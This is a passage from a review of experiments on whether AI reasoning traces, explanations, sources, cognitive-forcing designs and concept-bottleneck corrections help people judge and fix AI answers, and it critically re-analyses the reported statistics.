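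Chen and colleagues conclude that displayed reasoning crowds out people's own knowledge, because the accuracy gain from that knowledge shrank from 18.2 points to 15.0. But a gain can also shrink because people start from higher accuracy, and the researchers report that reasoning brought "modest accuracy gains" when people and the AI had the same information. If three paragraphs of reasoning raised accuracy by *m* points in the first half, they changed it by *m* − 3.2 points in the second, so they made the second set of decisions less accurate only if *m* was below 3.2.

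The agreement rates suggest that it was. With three paragraphs, agreement in the first half rose by 2.0 points. Unless reasoning also made people better at rejecting wrong recommendations, accuracy can't have risen by more than agreement did, since each extra agreement corrects at most one decision. That puts *m* between 0 and 2.0, and final accuracy in the second half between 1.2 and 3.2 points lower with reasoning than without. So the reasoning probably did some harm, but participants kept most of the benefit of what they knew.

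Participants read a rewritten version of Gemini's raw trace. The researchers had a model turn the trace into three reasons "that support the final decision", written in the first person as if it were still working out the answer. Chen and colleagues had expected reasoning to help partly because traces naturally contain inconsistencies and signs of uncertainty, but an instruction to support the decision would tend to remove both. The experiment is good evidence about one-sided reasoning written in the style of a trace, but weaker evidence about raw traces. Its relevance to commercial summaries depends on how much of the uncertainty expressed in the trace those summaries keep.

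### Judging answers that users can't work out themselves

Palod and colleagues used raw reasoning traces. They recruited high-school graduates who knew some mathematics, physics and chemistry, and showed them problems from a demanding Indian engineering entrance exam. Each participant judged whether eight answers from DeepSeek R1, four of which were wrong, were correct, and earned a 25-cent bonus for each correct judgement.

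The researchers assigned 25 people to each of five conditions. One group saw only the answers. The other four also saw either the trace, a summary of it, an after-the-fact explanation of why the answer was correct, or a two-sided explanation of why the answer might be correct and why it might not.

They introduce a measure called false trust:

false trust = wrong answers accepted ÷ all answers accepted

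Since half the answers were wrong, a person who accepted answers at random would score about 50 per cent on false trust. If only a tenth were wrong, the same person would score 10 per cent, so false trust scores aren't comparable between studies whose systems differ in accuracy. The measure also leaves out correct answers that people reject.

The paper's precision and recall figures allow a fuller comparison because they can be used to calculate the share of wrong answers that people accepted. Recall, *H*, is the share of right answers that people accepted, and precision, *P*, is the share of accepted answers that were right. With equal numbers of right and wrong answers, the share of wrong answers accepted is *H*(1 − *P*)/*P*. For traces, this is 76.0 × 42.1/57.9, or about 55 per cent.

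| Shown with the answer | Right answers accepted | Wrong answers accepted | Discrimination (*d′*) | Correct judgements | False trust |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 61% | 53% | 0.19 | 53.8% | 47.3% |
| Trace | 76% | 55% | 0.57 | 60.4% | 41.9% |
| Summary | 65% | 52% | 0.32 | 56.2% | 43.6% |
| After-the-fact explanation | 75% | 58% | 0.46 | 58.3% | 43.9% |
| Two-sided explanation | 68% | 47% | 0.54 | 60.4% | 40.9% |

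These results are much more favourable to traces than the paper's abstract suggests. Traces raised acceptance of right answers by 15 points and of wrong answers by about 2, but the abstract calls traces and after-the-fact explanations "persuasive but not informative" and says that they increase acceptance whether or not the answer is right. Another table, with slightly different totals, shows no increase for wrong answers (54.2 per cent without a trace and 54.0 with one). By this measure, traces improved discrimination as much as two-sided explanations did, although the abstract says that only two-sided explanations improved it. The group that saw nothing had the highest false trust, although the introduction says that traces and after-the-fact explanations significantly increased false trust compared with showing nothing.

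The significance tests don't show whether traces differ from no explanation in their effect, because every regression compares two-sided explanations with another condition. Only two comparisons of how well people judged the answers have *p*-values below the usual threshold of 0.05. People who saw two-sided explanations judged answers more accurately than people who saw no explanation (*p* = 0.032), and accepted fewer wrong answers than people who saw one-sided explanations (*p* = 0.017). Neither difference would remain significant after a standard correction for making four comparisons on each outcome, which lowers the threshold to 0.0125.

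In a simpler comparison in the same paper, people shown two-sided explanations were 7.3 points more accurate than those shown none, with a 95 per cent interval from −2.6 to 17.0. The regression's interval for this comparison, an odds ratio of 0.53 to 0.97, is surprisingly narrow. Treating the roughly 190 judgements in each group as independent gives a wider interval, about 0.50 to 1.11, although accounting for repeated judgements by the same people should normally widen an interval. An experiment would need about 90 people per condition to detect a 7-point difference four times out of five, even if their judgements were independent. The study is too small to show that either traces or two-sided explanations work, or that one is better than the other.

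Two-sided explanations were the only format that clearly lowered acceptance of wrong answers, from 53 to 47 per cent, while raising acceptance of right ones. But people who saw them accepted fewer right answers than people who saw traces. The two formats tied on accuracy because half the answers were wrong. If DeepSeek R1 had been right 90 per cent of the time and people had behaved the same way, they would have judged 73 per cent of answers correctly with traces and 66 per cent with two-sided explanations.

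The calculus example shows why people may reject a correct answer after reading arguments against it. DeepSeek R1's answer was correct, so the second model had no actual mistake to point out and listed possible ones instead, such as misapplying the symmetry rule. A mathematician would see that none of these had occurred, but a student who can't follow the calculation might take the list as a reason to doubt the answer.

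Palod and colleagues also asked participants whether the text had helped them understand how the AI reached its answer. Participants said it had for 83 per cent of the after-the-fact explanations but only 56.5 per cent of the traces, although the trace was the only one of these texts that the model had produced before it answered. Participants accepted the answer 87 per cent of the time when they found the trace helpful and 36 per cent when they found it unhelpful. They correctly judged whether the answer was right 56 per cent of the time when they found the trace helpful and 67 per cent when they did not.

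These figures imply that 56 per cent of answers with traces rated unhelpful were wrong, compared with 45 per cent of those with traces rated helpful. Traces may therefore look slightly worse when the answer is wrong, which users need in order to catch errors by reading them. But the difference is small, and some people may have rated a trace unhelpful because they had already rejected the answer.

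### Explanations, sources and confident wording

In a larger study of ordinary factual questions, Kim and colleagues gave 308 American adults eight yes-or-no questions each, such as whether more than two-thirds of South Americans live in Brazil. They chose questions that fewer than half of pilot participants had answered correctly. A fictional assistant called Theta answered half of the questions wrongly. Its replies came with or without an explanation, and with or without links to three sources.

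The researchers deliberately used after-the-fact explanations. For every question, they asked ChatGPT to explain why the right answer was correct and, separately, why the wrong answer was correct.

| Shown with the answer | Right answers accepted | Wrong answers accepted | Correct final answers overall |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 67.2% | 78.2% | 44.5% |
| Explanation | 78.2% | 82.8% | 47.7% |
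| Sources | 73.4% | 68.2% | 52.6% |
| Explanation and sources | 79.9% | 76.9% | 51.5% |

The last column averages people's accuracy when Theta was right and when it was wrong. Even without an explanation, people accepted more wrong answers than right ones, because most people guess wrong on these questions. Explanations increased acceptance of both. They also made people less likely to want to ask a follow-up question. When Theta was wrong, the share who wanted to ask one fell from 65 to 28 per cent. An explanation may therefore discourage the checking that would expose a mistake.

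Providing sources lowered acceptance of wrong answers by 10 points when there was no explanation, although participants clicked on a link in only about 28 per cent of cases. Kim and colleagues found that all the sources were real, relevant and mostly accurate, so the study tested sources under favourable conditions. People who don't click on links might trust a chatbot's invented references just as much.

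Some of the explanations contradicted the answers they were supposed to support. In the Brazil example, Theta said yes, then gave populations of 213 million for Brazil and about 430 million for the continent, which puts Brazil's share at roughly half. Kim and colleagues found that participants accepted wrong answers less often when the explanation contained such an inconsistency than when it was consistent or there was no explanation. Only three of the twelve explanations for wrong answers had this flaw, and the researchers did not assign it at random, so those questions may have differed in other ways. Still, showing reasoning is supposed to help users catch errors in this way, and the error in the Brazil example took only simple arithmetic to find.

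Most explanations don't reveal the answer like this. In *What Large Language Models Know and What People Think They Know*, Steyvers, Tejeda and colleagues (2024) asked 301 people to estimate the probability that answers from GPT-3.5, PaLM2 and GPT-4o were right. When people saw the models' default explanations, they generally overestimated the accuracy of the answers to multiple-choice questions.

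Steyvers and colleagues measured discrimination as the chance that a randomly chosen right answer was judged more likely to be correct than a randomly chosen wrong one, where 0.5 is no better than guessing. People scored about 0.59 to 0.60, while the probabilities that the models assigned to their answers scored 0.75 to 0.78. Those probabilities contained useful information about which answers were doubtful, but the models' explanations mostly did not convey it.

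In a second experiment, the researchers varied the length and wording of the explanations. Longer explanations made people more confident without improving their discrimination, which averaged 0.54 for long explanations and 0.57 for a bare statement such as "I am not sure that the answer is [B]". People gave much lower estimates when a reply began by admitting uncertainty.

Steyvers and colleagues then selected the responses whose wording matched the model's internal probability. People who saw these responses made better-calibrated estimates and were better at distinguishing right from wrong answers than people who saw the default explanations. But they did not answer more questions correctly themselves, and Zhang and colleagues had found something similar with confidence scores. Knowing which answers to doubt may still be useful when a user can look up the answer or ask an expert.

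### Finding mistakes in the reasoning itself

People might not benefit from a model's reasoning because they miss its flaws, or because they notice them and accept the answer anyway. In *Critical or Compliant?*, Park, Deng and colleagues (2025) asked participants about the flaws directly. Each of the 800 participants saw one picture with a description of a social situation, a model's verdict on whether the behaviour was morally acceptable, and the model's reasoning. The researchers had checked the original reasoning for errors, then edited some of it so that it left out an important step, contradicted itself or mentioned something that wasn't there.

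| Reasoning | Said it contained an error | Agreement with the verdict (1–7) | Trust (1–7) |
|---|---|---|---|
| No planted error | 15.5% | 4.21 | 3.23 |
| Missing step | 39.4% | 4.00 | 2.86 |
| Contradiction | 69.0% | 3.52 | 2.33 |
| Invented detail | 66.3% | 3.38 | 2.22 |

Participants found most of the contradictions and invented details, and they agreed less with those verdicts. Missing steps were much harder to spot because a reader has to work out what should have been there, whereas a contradiction is visible on the page. Some participants may also have thought the missing step was too obvious to state, which isn't always a mistake.

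Missing steps are also common. Park and colleagues used a language model, with human checks on a sample, to classify errors in the unedited reasoning of six systems. They found omissions in roughly 56 to 68 per cent of cases. Participants probably achieved higher rates than chatbot users would, because they were explicitly asked whether the reasoning contained an error and chatbot users are not.

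People who missed a planted error agreed with the verdict about as much as people who saw reasoning without one (4.08 and 4.21), while those who found the error averaged 3.30. Noticing a flaw may lower reliance, but people who already disliked the verdict may also have looked harder for a flaw. This second explanation is especially likely for moral questions, because participants arrive with opinions and have no agreed answer to check against.

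The researchers also varied the tone of the reasoning. Participants reported an error in 50 per cent of cases when the reasoning used words such as "might" and "perhaps", 47 per cent when the wording was neutral, and 40.5 per cent when it used words such as "definitely" and "obvious". Park and colleagues conclude that a confident tone suppresses scrutiny. But these percentages seem to include reasoning without planted errors, because they average 46, close to the average for all four rows of the table (48) and well below the average for the three kinds of flawed reasoning (58). Participants may therefore have reported fewer errors partly because they raised fewer false alarms, which would make a confident tone less harmful than it looks. Tone had no detectable effect on agreement or reported trust.

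### Why the results differ

In all the experiments, one-sided explanations made people more willing to accept an answer. The results differ on whether reasoning also helps people tell right answers from wrong ones, and much of this difference probably comes from the kinds of text shown. Chen and colleagues showed reasons selected to support the recommendation, and Kim and colleagues showed arguments for whichever answer they had assigned. Palod and colleagues showed traces that still included the passages where the model reconsidered, and these produced the most favourable result for showing reasoning, though from a small group.

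Participants' prior knowledge also matters. In the hiring task, they had information that should have led them to overrule the AI, so accepting its advice more often overall made their decisions worse. The students judging exam answers had little other information, so accepting more often helped them whenever the answer was right. A company could therefore see better decisions after adding reasoning to a tool for beginners, and worse ones after adding it to a tool for staff who know the customers personally.

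The studies also seem to conflict on length, but they tested it in different ways. Longer explanations raised confidence in the experiment by Steyvers and colleagues, while in the hiring task used by Chen and colleagues, three paragraphs persuaded people no more than one did. Steyvers and colleagues compared replies of about 9 words with explanations of up to 115 and asked for a probability, which can register a small change in confidence. Chen and colleagues recorded a yes-or-no decision from people who had already committed to a first answer.

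The findings on contradictions and missing steps raise a concern about reasoning summaries, which most large companies show. Shortening a trace removes steps, and readers are bad at noticing missing steps. It may also remove the contradictions and expressions of doubt that readers do notice. Consistent with this, discrimination in Palod and colleagues' figures was lower with summaries (0.32) than with traces (0.57), but with 25 people in each group the difference could easily be due to chance. Raw traces aren't an obvious substitute because they can run to many pages, and few users would read them. Summaries might work better if designers instructed the model to keep any step it had changed or expressed doubt about, and to mark where it had left out a calculation.

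## What makes people check an AI's answer

Few people will read several pages of raw reasoning to check one answer, even if the reasoning contains the mistake. The third premise of the argument for showing reasoning is that users will check what they see because checking is worth the effort. Designers can try to make checking easier, make it harder to skip, or help users learn when it is worthwhile.

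### Weighing the cost of a check

Vasconcelos, Jörke and colleagues (2022) argue in *Explanations Can Reduce Overreliance on AI Systems During Decision-Making* that over-reliance on AI is a strategic choice, though people may not make it consciously. Someone given an AI's answer can do the task herself, check the answer, or accept it, and she weighs the time and effort of each option against the benefit of being right. Other researchers often attribute over-reliance to mental shortcuts or misplaced trust.

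In a simple version of this account, the AI is wrong with probability *e*, a check finds and fixes an error with probability *r*, fixing it is worth *v*, and the check costs *k*. Checking is then worthwhile when

*e* × *r* × *v* > *k*

An explanation can give people more reason to check an answer by lowering *k* or raising *r*. If reading it takes as much effort as doing the task unaided, it does neither.

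Vasconcelos and colleagues tested the account in five experiments with 731 people recruited online. Participants decided which of four exits led out of a maze. A simulated AI suggested an exit and was normally right 80 per cent of the time, close to the 83.5 per cent people scored alone in pilot trials. Some participants also saw the AI's route as a highlighted line. When the suggestion was wrong, the line went through a wall, so anyone who followed it could find the mistake.

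On small mazes (10 × 10 squares) and medium ones (25 × 25), the line made no detectable difference to how often people accepted wrong exits. On large mazes (50 × 50), it reduced over-reliance and appeared to raise accuracy. The researchers had predicted a benefit on medium mazes too, and suggest those mazes were not hard enough. They may be right, but this explanation would be difficult to refute if researchers could decide what counts as hard after seeing the results.

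In the second experiment, people got the same route as written directions ("left, up, right"). On medium and large mazes, they accepted more wrong exits with the directions than with the highlighted line. They did no better with the directions than with no explanation. The directions contained enough information to catch the error, but people had to trace each step on the maze to use them.

In a small third experiment, the line turned blue after it crossed a wall. None of the 15 people who saw this version accepted a wrong exit. Each saw only three wrong suggestions, so the true acceptance rate may not be zero, but people seem very unlikely to accept an answer once they can see it is wrong.

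In the fourth experiment, participants accepted fewer wrong exits from the AI when each correct answer earned 50 cents than when it earned one cent. For a participant who expects the AI to be wrong one time in five and is sure to fix any error she checks for, a check is worth 10 cents at the higher reward and 0.2 cents at the lower one. At the usual rate of pay in these experiments, $4 for 20 minutes, the higher reward justifies 30 seconds of checking and the lower one about half a second.

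The fifth experiment measured how much people valued explanations. Participants chose between earning 100 credits with only the AI's suggestion and earning fewer credits with an explanation as well. The experiment changed the lower offer after each choice to find the amount at which a participant valued the two options equally. People gave up more credits for explanations that saved them more work. They gave up about 17 more for a highlighted line on medium mazes than on small ones, and about 19 more for a highlighted line than for written directions.

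Vasconcelos and colleagues use this account to explain why Bansal and colleagues found that explanations did not reduce over-reliance. Reviews may have been so easy to judge that explanations saved no effort, while the explanations for the law-school questions may have been too hard to follow. This is plausible, but Bansal and colleagues did not measure the effort involved. The maze explanations also contained a visible error whenever the answer was wrong, and few real explanations expose mistakes so clearly.

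The inequality also implies that people will check less as systems improve. If an AI's error rate falls from 20 per cent to 1 per cent, a check is worth a twentieth as much, although each remaining error may be just as harmful. People who approve an agent's actions all day face this problem at every prompt.

### Explanations that make an answer easy to verify

*In Search of Verifiability* (Fok and Weld, 2023) argues that explanations improve individual decisions only to the extent that they let people verify the answer. It compares a useful explanation to the solution of a mathematical puzzle that is hard to solve but easy to check. For example, it can take an enormous search to decide whether the points of a network can be coloured with three colours so that no two connected points match, but anyone can check a proposed colouring by looking at each connection once.

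A maze with its route drawn in works the same way, because following a route is much quicker than finding one. But a line that goes through a wall shows only that the AI's route is invalid, not that the maze has no valid route. And if the question is which of three exits is nearest, a correct route to one exit isn't enough, because the user would need to see the shortest route to each.

A cited source can also make an answer easy to verify, provided the source is trustworthy and the relevant passage is easy to find. If an AI gives Ulm as Albert Einstein's birthplace and highlights the supporting sentence in a trusted encyclopaedia, the reader can confirm the answer in seconds. In the experiment by Kim and colleagues, participants clicked on a link in only about 28 per cent of cases. A highlighted quotation would have let them check the answer without clicking.

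A heat map on a lung scan can expose some bad reasons for an AI's finding, but it rarely lets a radiologist verify that the finding is right. If the map highlights a mark outside the lung, she has good reason to doubt the finding, but it may still be right, and she has to read the scan from the beginning to find out. If the map highlights a suspicious patch inside the lung, she still has to decide whether the patch is cancer, which was the original question.

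Easy verification helps only slightly when the AI is usually wrong, but much more when it is usually right. Fok and Weld imagine a person who classifies 80 per cent of images correctly alone and an AI that classifies only 10 per cent correctly. If she can always tell when the AI is right, she accepts those answers and does the rest herself. If she is as accurate as usual on the rest, her accuracy is:

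0.10 + 0.90 × 0.80 = 0.82

The same calculation gives 96 per cent for an AI that is right 80 per cent of the time. This is the most she could gain from checking the AI's answers, and it assumes that checking never fails.

Fok and Weld support their claim with a table of 29 results from earlier studies. In all five where they judged that the explanation allowed verification, people and AI together did better than either alone. That happened in only three of the other 24, and in those three it also happened without explanations. However, Fok and Weld decided for themselves which explanations allowed verification. The evidence would be stronger if people who didn't know the results had made those judgements.

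The maze experiments suggest that being able to verify an answer isn't enough. Written directions let people verify the answer, but doing so took too much work to help. Fok and Weld allow for this by treating verifiability as a matter of degree, so their account is close to that of Vasconcelos and colleagues.

They also argue that, for a single decision, faithfulness matters much less than verifiability. So when the user can check the answer itself, as with a mathematical proof, there is less reason to insist on the first premise, that the display matches what produced the output.

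Some answers can't be verified when the decision is made. Whether a defendant will commit another crime depends partly on events that haven't happened yet, so no explanation could let a judge confirm the prediction. Yet experiments on explanations often use predictions like this.

### Making people think before they accept

Another approach is to make accepting an answer without thought more difficult. Psychologists call such measures cognitive forcing functions. Buçinca and colleagues (2021), in *To Trust or to Think*, tested three of them:

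- **Decide first:** the user gives an answer, then sees the AI's suggestion and may change her mind.
- **Wait:** the suggestion appears after 30 seconds.
- **Ask for it:** the suggestion appears only if the user clicks a button.

The analysis covered 199 people recruited online. For each photograph of a meal, they had to choose the ingredient highest in carbohydrates and replace it with a similar-tasting one with fewer. A simulated AI, right 75 per cent of the time, suggested replacements and showed how each would affect carbohydrates and flavour. When it was wrong, it missed the main source of carbohydrates and suggested replacing another ingredient. The comparison groups saw the suggestion and explanation immediately, sometimes with the AI's confidence level.

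| | No AI | Suggestion shown immediately | Forcing designs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Followed the AI's wrong choice of ingredient | – | 64% | 48% |
| Chose the right ingredient when the AI was wrong | 49% | 8% | 27% |
| Chose the right ingredient across all meals | 42% | 56% | 57% |

The forcing designs reduced over-reliance when people chose which ingredient to replace, though people using them still did much worse than people with no AI on meals where the AI was wrong. For the full decision, which included choosing the replacement, over-reliance fell from 30 to 26 per cent, which was not statistically significant. The three designs had similar effects.

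With forcing, people caught more of the AI's errors, but their overall accuracy hardly changed. The AI was wrong on a quarter of the meals, so the averages in the table imply that when it was right, people chose the right ingredient about 72 per cent of the time if its suggestion appeared immediately and about 67 per cent with forcing. This drop apparently cancelled most of the gain from catching errors.

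When the AI was wrong, people did best with the forcing designs, but they rated these designs as more complex (2.95 on a five-point scale, compared with 2.64). They also trusted them slightly less and were slightly less inclined to use them often, though these differences were not significant.

Buçinca and colleagues warn that forcing may mainly help people who enjoy thinking hard. On meals where the AI was wrong, forcing significantly improved these people's full decisions, but not those of other participants. However, both groups improved by similar amounts at finding the right ingredient (21 and 17 percentage points), so the evidence for a difference is weak.

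A newer form of cognitive forcing leaves part of the explanation for the user to complete. *Cognitive Forcing for Better Decision-Making* (2025) tested these partial explanations with 264 people looking for the shortest path through a network and 210 people correcting spelling and grammar. It reports that partial explanations reduced over-reliance on the AI.

*To Rely or Not to Rely?* (Bo, Wan and Anderson, 2024) compared three further measures for language models. In the study, 400 people answered two difficult law-school admission questions and estimated the contents of two jars from photographs, one of chickpeas and one of jellybeans. Everyone answered first, then saw advice from GPT-4o and answered again. One group saw only the advice. The others saw it with a reminder to verify it, with highlighting on words to which the model had assigned a low probability, or without the final answer,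 so that they had to work it out from the argument.

On the law-school questions, highlighting and hidden answers made people better at keeping their own answer when the advice was wrong. They also seemed to make people less willing to follow good advice, but that decrease was not significant. Only the reminder improved appropriate reliance, meaning that people followed more good advice and less bad advice, and it had no such effect on the jar estimates. None of the interventions significantly changed accuracy on either task.

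The one-line reminder worked on the law-school questions even though it contained no reasoning, which counts against the argument that people need to see how a system reached its answer. But the researchers compared several measures on two tasks, so one good result could be due to chance. Each participant also saw the reminder only a few times, and Bo and colleagues caution that people may learn to ignore a warning that never changes.

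On the law-school questions, people were right 36.0 per cent of the time before seeing the model's advice and 46.1 per cent after. They would have reached 62.1 per cent if they had always chosen correctly between their own answer and the model's. Everyone in the study had to answer before seeing the advice, so answering first was not enough on its own to close the gap.

### Evidence in place of a recommendation

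All these designs still recommend an answer. Miller (2023), in *Explainable AI is Dead, Long Live Explainable AI!*, proposes systems that instead help people test their own hypotheses, which he calls evaluative AI. A doctor would choose a diagnosis to consider, and the system would show the evidence for and against it without recommending a diagnosis. *Visual Evaluative AI* (2024) describes a program that does this for photographs of skin lesions. The two-sided explanations that Palod and colleagues tested instead contained arguments for and against an answer the AI had already given.

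The skin program uses a measure called weight of evidence. For a piece of evidence *e* and a hypothesis *h*, the usual definition is:

weight = log [ P(*e* if *h* is true) ÷ P(*e* if *h* is false) ]

Suppose, using invented figures, that an irregular border appears in 60 per cent of melanomas and 20 per cent of other lesions. This feature would have a weight of log 3, or about 1.1, in favour of melanoma. A feature more common in other lesions would have a negative weight. The doctor can then look for each feature in the photograph, which is easier than judging a diagnosis as a whole.

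*Towards the New XAI* (Le, Miller and colleagues, 2024) tested the approach in experiments with people. It led to more accurate decisions and less reliance on the AI than giving a recommendation did, but slightly more under-reliance. It also did better than showing an explanation without a recommendation. The result is encouraging, but the team includes the person who proposed the idea, and independent researchers have yet to show how well it works for busy doctors.

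Withholding the recommendation can also lead to worse decisions when the AI is much more accurate than the user, because the user may weigh good evidence badly. Miller accepts that recommendations may be best for some purposes, such as decisions made at scale.

### Learning from results

People could also learn when to check by finding out which of the AI's answers were wrong. They would learn how often the AI makes mistakes, and perhaps which explanations tend to come with those mistakes. Berger and colleagues looked for this effect in the 74 studies that Vaccaro and colleagues collected, using synergy as the measure.

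| | With outcome feedback | Without outcome feedback |
|---|---|---|
| All conditions | 0.12 (−0.28 to 0.34) | −0.17 (−0.37 to 0.00) |
| Conditions with explanations | 0.30 (−0.18 to 0.48) | −0.31 (−0.48 to −0.11) |

People who got explanations but no feedback clearly did worse than the person or the AI alone, whichever was better. People who got both seemed to do better, but the 95 per cent credible interval includes zero. The estimated difference between these two groups was 0.60 (95 per cent credible interval 0 to 0.94). Without explanations, there was no good evidence that feedback made a difference.

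Berger and colleagues conclude that explanations help mainly when people can learn from feedback how reliable the AI is. This conclusion rests on a fragile correlation across studies. Only 10 of the 74 studies gave feedback in any condition, and they provided 24 measured effects for explanations with feedback, compared with 148 for explanations without it. None of them randomly assigned which participants received feedback.

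Studies that gave feedback may have differed in other ways, such as by using tasks on which people and AI were equally accurate, which makes synergy easier to achieve. Berger and colleagues repeated the analysis, adjusting for each of the other factors that Vaccaro and colleagues had considered, and the effects stayed in the same direction. This is reassuring, but the adjustments can't rule out differences that nobody recorded.

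In experiments by Bansal and colleagues that gave participants feedback, people working with an AI did better than either people or the AI alone. They did about as well when the AI gave no explanations. So when a study includes both explanations and feedback, a better joint result doesn't show that the explanations contributed to it.

In *Impact of Model Interpretability and Outcome Feedback on Trust in AI*, Ahn and colleagues (2024) varied feedback by random assignment, which can separate the effect of feedback from other differences between studies. But a change in trust would not be enough to support Berger and colleagues' conclusion, which is about performance.

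Many jobs also provide poor feedback. A bank may wait years to learn whether a borrower repays a loan, and it never learns whether the applicants it refused would have repaid. Berger and colleagues acknowledge that people learn little when feedback is late or unreliable, or when nothing they can see predicts the AI's errors. In three studies with detailed records, participants learned to follow an AI that outperformed them, but only when they had informative signals.

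### Checking in real conversations

Outside experiments, nobody assigns people a task or pays them to find mistakes. In the chatbot conversations that Biswas and Lin studied, users disputed the answer or asked the chatbot to support it in 28.7 per cent of replies to checkable statements. The rate varied widely between conversations. In the most sceptical tenth of conversations with at least five such exchanges, users questioned or disputed more than 70 per cent of the answers.

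The most sceptical conversations were more common when people wanted technical help (14.0 per cent of conversations) or information (12.4 per cent) than when they wanted help with writing (5.2 per cent). The cost-benefit account may explain this. Someone who tries a suggested repair soon finds out whether it works, without having to look for feedback, but there is no comparable test for a draft letter.

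The wording of an answer only weakly predicted how the user would reply. A statistical model that used features such as expressions of uncertainty and links scored 0.551, where 0.5 is chance. A model that used the topic, the type of request and the position in the conversation scored 0.592. Visible reasoning text was not consistently associated with how users replied. In one collection of conversations, users were relatively more likely to dispute answers that came with it, and in the other they were relatively more likely to ask for support.

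Most answers gave users no easy way to verify them. About 32 per cent appealed to research, experts or another outside authority, but only 1.3 per cent contained a web address. The first figure may be too high because the software that detected these appeals made mistakes, and the second may be too low because the records may have lost some links. Even after a rough correction for the software's mistakes, answers that appealed to authority outnumbered those with a web address by about 16 to 1.

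Biswas and Lin could observe only the checks that users made by messaging the chatbot, such as asking whether it was sure. This takes only a few seconds, but the reply comes from the same system that made the claim. Unless the reply includes a source or calculation that the user can inspect, she can verify the second answer no better than the first.

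## Correcting a model's output, reasoning or plan

A user who finds a mistake in an AI's answer can disregard the answer, but she may also want the system to act on what she found. The fourth premise of the argument for showing reasoning is that her correction takes effect. How much the correction changes, including things she didn't mean to change, depends on what she edits.

| What the user changes | What the change affects | What it can break |
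|---|---|---|
| One output | That case only | Nothing, but the system will repeat the mistake |
| The model's future behaviour | Every later case | Cases the model used to get right |
| An intermediate step | The output calculated from that step | An output that was right despite the wrong step |
| A plan not yet carried out | Every action that depends on the changed part | Later steps that needed the old result |

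When a radiologist deletes a false finding of pneumonia from an AI-generated report, she corrects only that output. The program will make the same mistake on the next similar X-ray, and she will have to catch it again.

### Retraining a model through corrections

Jerry Fails and Dan Olsen described a way to make corrections last in *Interactive Machine Learning* (2003). Their tool, Crayons, let a designer build a skin detector for camera images by painting over some skin and some background. Crayons quickly trained a classifier on the painted pixels and coloured the image to show how it would label the rest. The designer painted over the mistakes, and Crayons retrained the classifier each time, until she was satisfied.

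A correction in this loop can turn correct labels into incorrect ones. The designer notices this immediately in a picture, but someone who retrains an email filter sees only the messages she happens to open. Crayons also showed what the classifier did but not why.

In *Principles of Explanatory Debugging to Personalize Interactive Machine Learning* (2015), Kulesza, Burnett and colleagues describe a program that sorted messages about hockey and baseball and showed which words had counted towards each prediction and how heavily. Users could move a message to the right folder, as in an ordinary filter, but could also add words, remove them or change their weights. In an experiment with 77 people, those who used this program understood it 52 per cent better than people with an ordinary version understood theirs, and corrected mistakes up to twice as efficiently.

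This is some of the best evidence that seeing a system's reasoning helps people correct it. However, the ordinary version lacked both the explanations and the controls for changing words, so the experiment doesn't show how much each contributed. The task also made correction easier, because the program used a simple method that weights each word towards one sport or the other, and anyone who follows the two sports knows where "goalie" belongs. A neural network that reads X-rays has no such list of weights for a user to adjust.

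### Concept bottleneck models

Designers can instead build a network with an editable step in the middle. Koh, Nguyen and colleagues (2020), in *Concept Bottleneck Models*, trained networks that first predict features people have names for, called concepts, and then calculate the output from those concepts alone:

concepts = *g*(image), output = *f*(concepts)

One model graded knee arthritis using ten concepts that radiologists assess, such as bone spurs and narrowing of the joint space. Another identified 200 species of bird using 112 attributes, such as wing colour. The training pictures needed labels for the concepts as well as the final answer, but a user can change the value the model gave a concept, and the model will then use the new value to predict the final answer again.

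Suppose, to use an invented formula, that a model calculates:

grade = 2 × narrowing + 1 × spur

Each concept is 1 if present and 0 if absent. Suppose a patient has a narrowed joint space but no bone spur, so the correct grade is 2. The model marks both as present and returns a grade of 3. The radiologist sees that the apparent spur is a flaw in the image and changes its value to 0, and the model then returns 2. The change in grade also shows her how much the spur had affected the model's output.

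This structure had little effect on accuracy. The best bottleneck model misidentified 19.9 per cent of the birds, compared with 17.5 per cent for an ordinary network, and on knees the bottleneck models did at least as well. To measure how much corrections helped, Koh and colleagues replaced predicted concepts with the true values from the data. Correcting two of the ten knee concepts reduced the typical error from more than 0.4 of a grade to about 0.3, on a scale from 0 to 3. Software made these corrections, so the result assumes a user who never misjudges a concept.

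Even perfect corrections spoil some right answers. *Multimodal Concept Bottleneck Models* (2026) reports the effect of correcting concepts across two whole test sets:

| | Wrong outputs fixed | Right outputs spoiled | Accuracy before | Accuracy after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Everyday photographs | 41.1% | 2.7% | 81.7% | 87.1% |
| Birds | 60.7% | 9.9% | 76.5% | 83.2% |

On birds, the corrections gained 14.3 percentage points by fixing errors and lost 7.6 by creating new ones.

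### Why a true correction can make the output worse

Two errors may partly cancel each other, so correcting only one can make the result worse. Suppose the knee model misses the same patient's narrowing and reports a spur that isn't there. It returns a grade of 1, but the correct grade is 2. If the radiologist corrects only the spur, the grade falls to 0. She has to correct the narrowing as well to reach 2.

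A concept's value may also contain more information than its name suggests. Models usually give each concept a value between 0 and 1, and training can make the exact value encode something else. A "spur" value of 0.7 rather than 0.6 might partly reflect how severe the arthritis looks overall. *In Defense of Information Leakage in Concept-based Models* (2026) calls this task leakage, which it defines as a predicted concept containing information about the answer that the concept itself does not. When the user sets the value to 0, she deletes this information too. Koh and colleagues saw a similar effect in a model they had trained to prioritise predicting the final grade far above predicting the concepts. Its error increased slightly when they gave it the true concepts.

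Designers sometimes add a direct path from the image to the output because their list of concepts leaves out something important. This improves accuracy, but after the radiologist has set the spur concept to 0, the model may still respond to the apparent spur through the direct path.

Verghese, Soelistyo and colleagues (2026), in *Harmful Partial Interventions and Benign Leakage in Concept-based Models*, measure the damage as follows, where *S* is the set of concepts the user corrects:

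harm(*S*) = average error after correcting *S* − average error before

Earlier work argued that leakage is harmless if the model keeps all the information the listed concepts leave out, and if what it knows about each listed concept stays in that concept's own value. Verghese and colleagues prove that corrections can do any amount of harm even when the second condition holds exactly and the first very nearly holds. They constructed such cases for the proof, which doesn't show how common they are.

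Partial corrections matter most in practice because a model may have hundreds of concepts and no user will check them all. Verghese and colleagues found that training a model to do well when every concept is correct did not reliably prevent harm when a user corrected only a few. When they also added a penalty for any increase in error as concepts were corrected one by one, this harm became much rarer and smaller. A buyer of such a system could reasonably ask how it behaves after one or two corrections.

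### When people make the corrections

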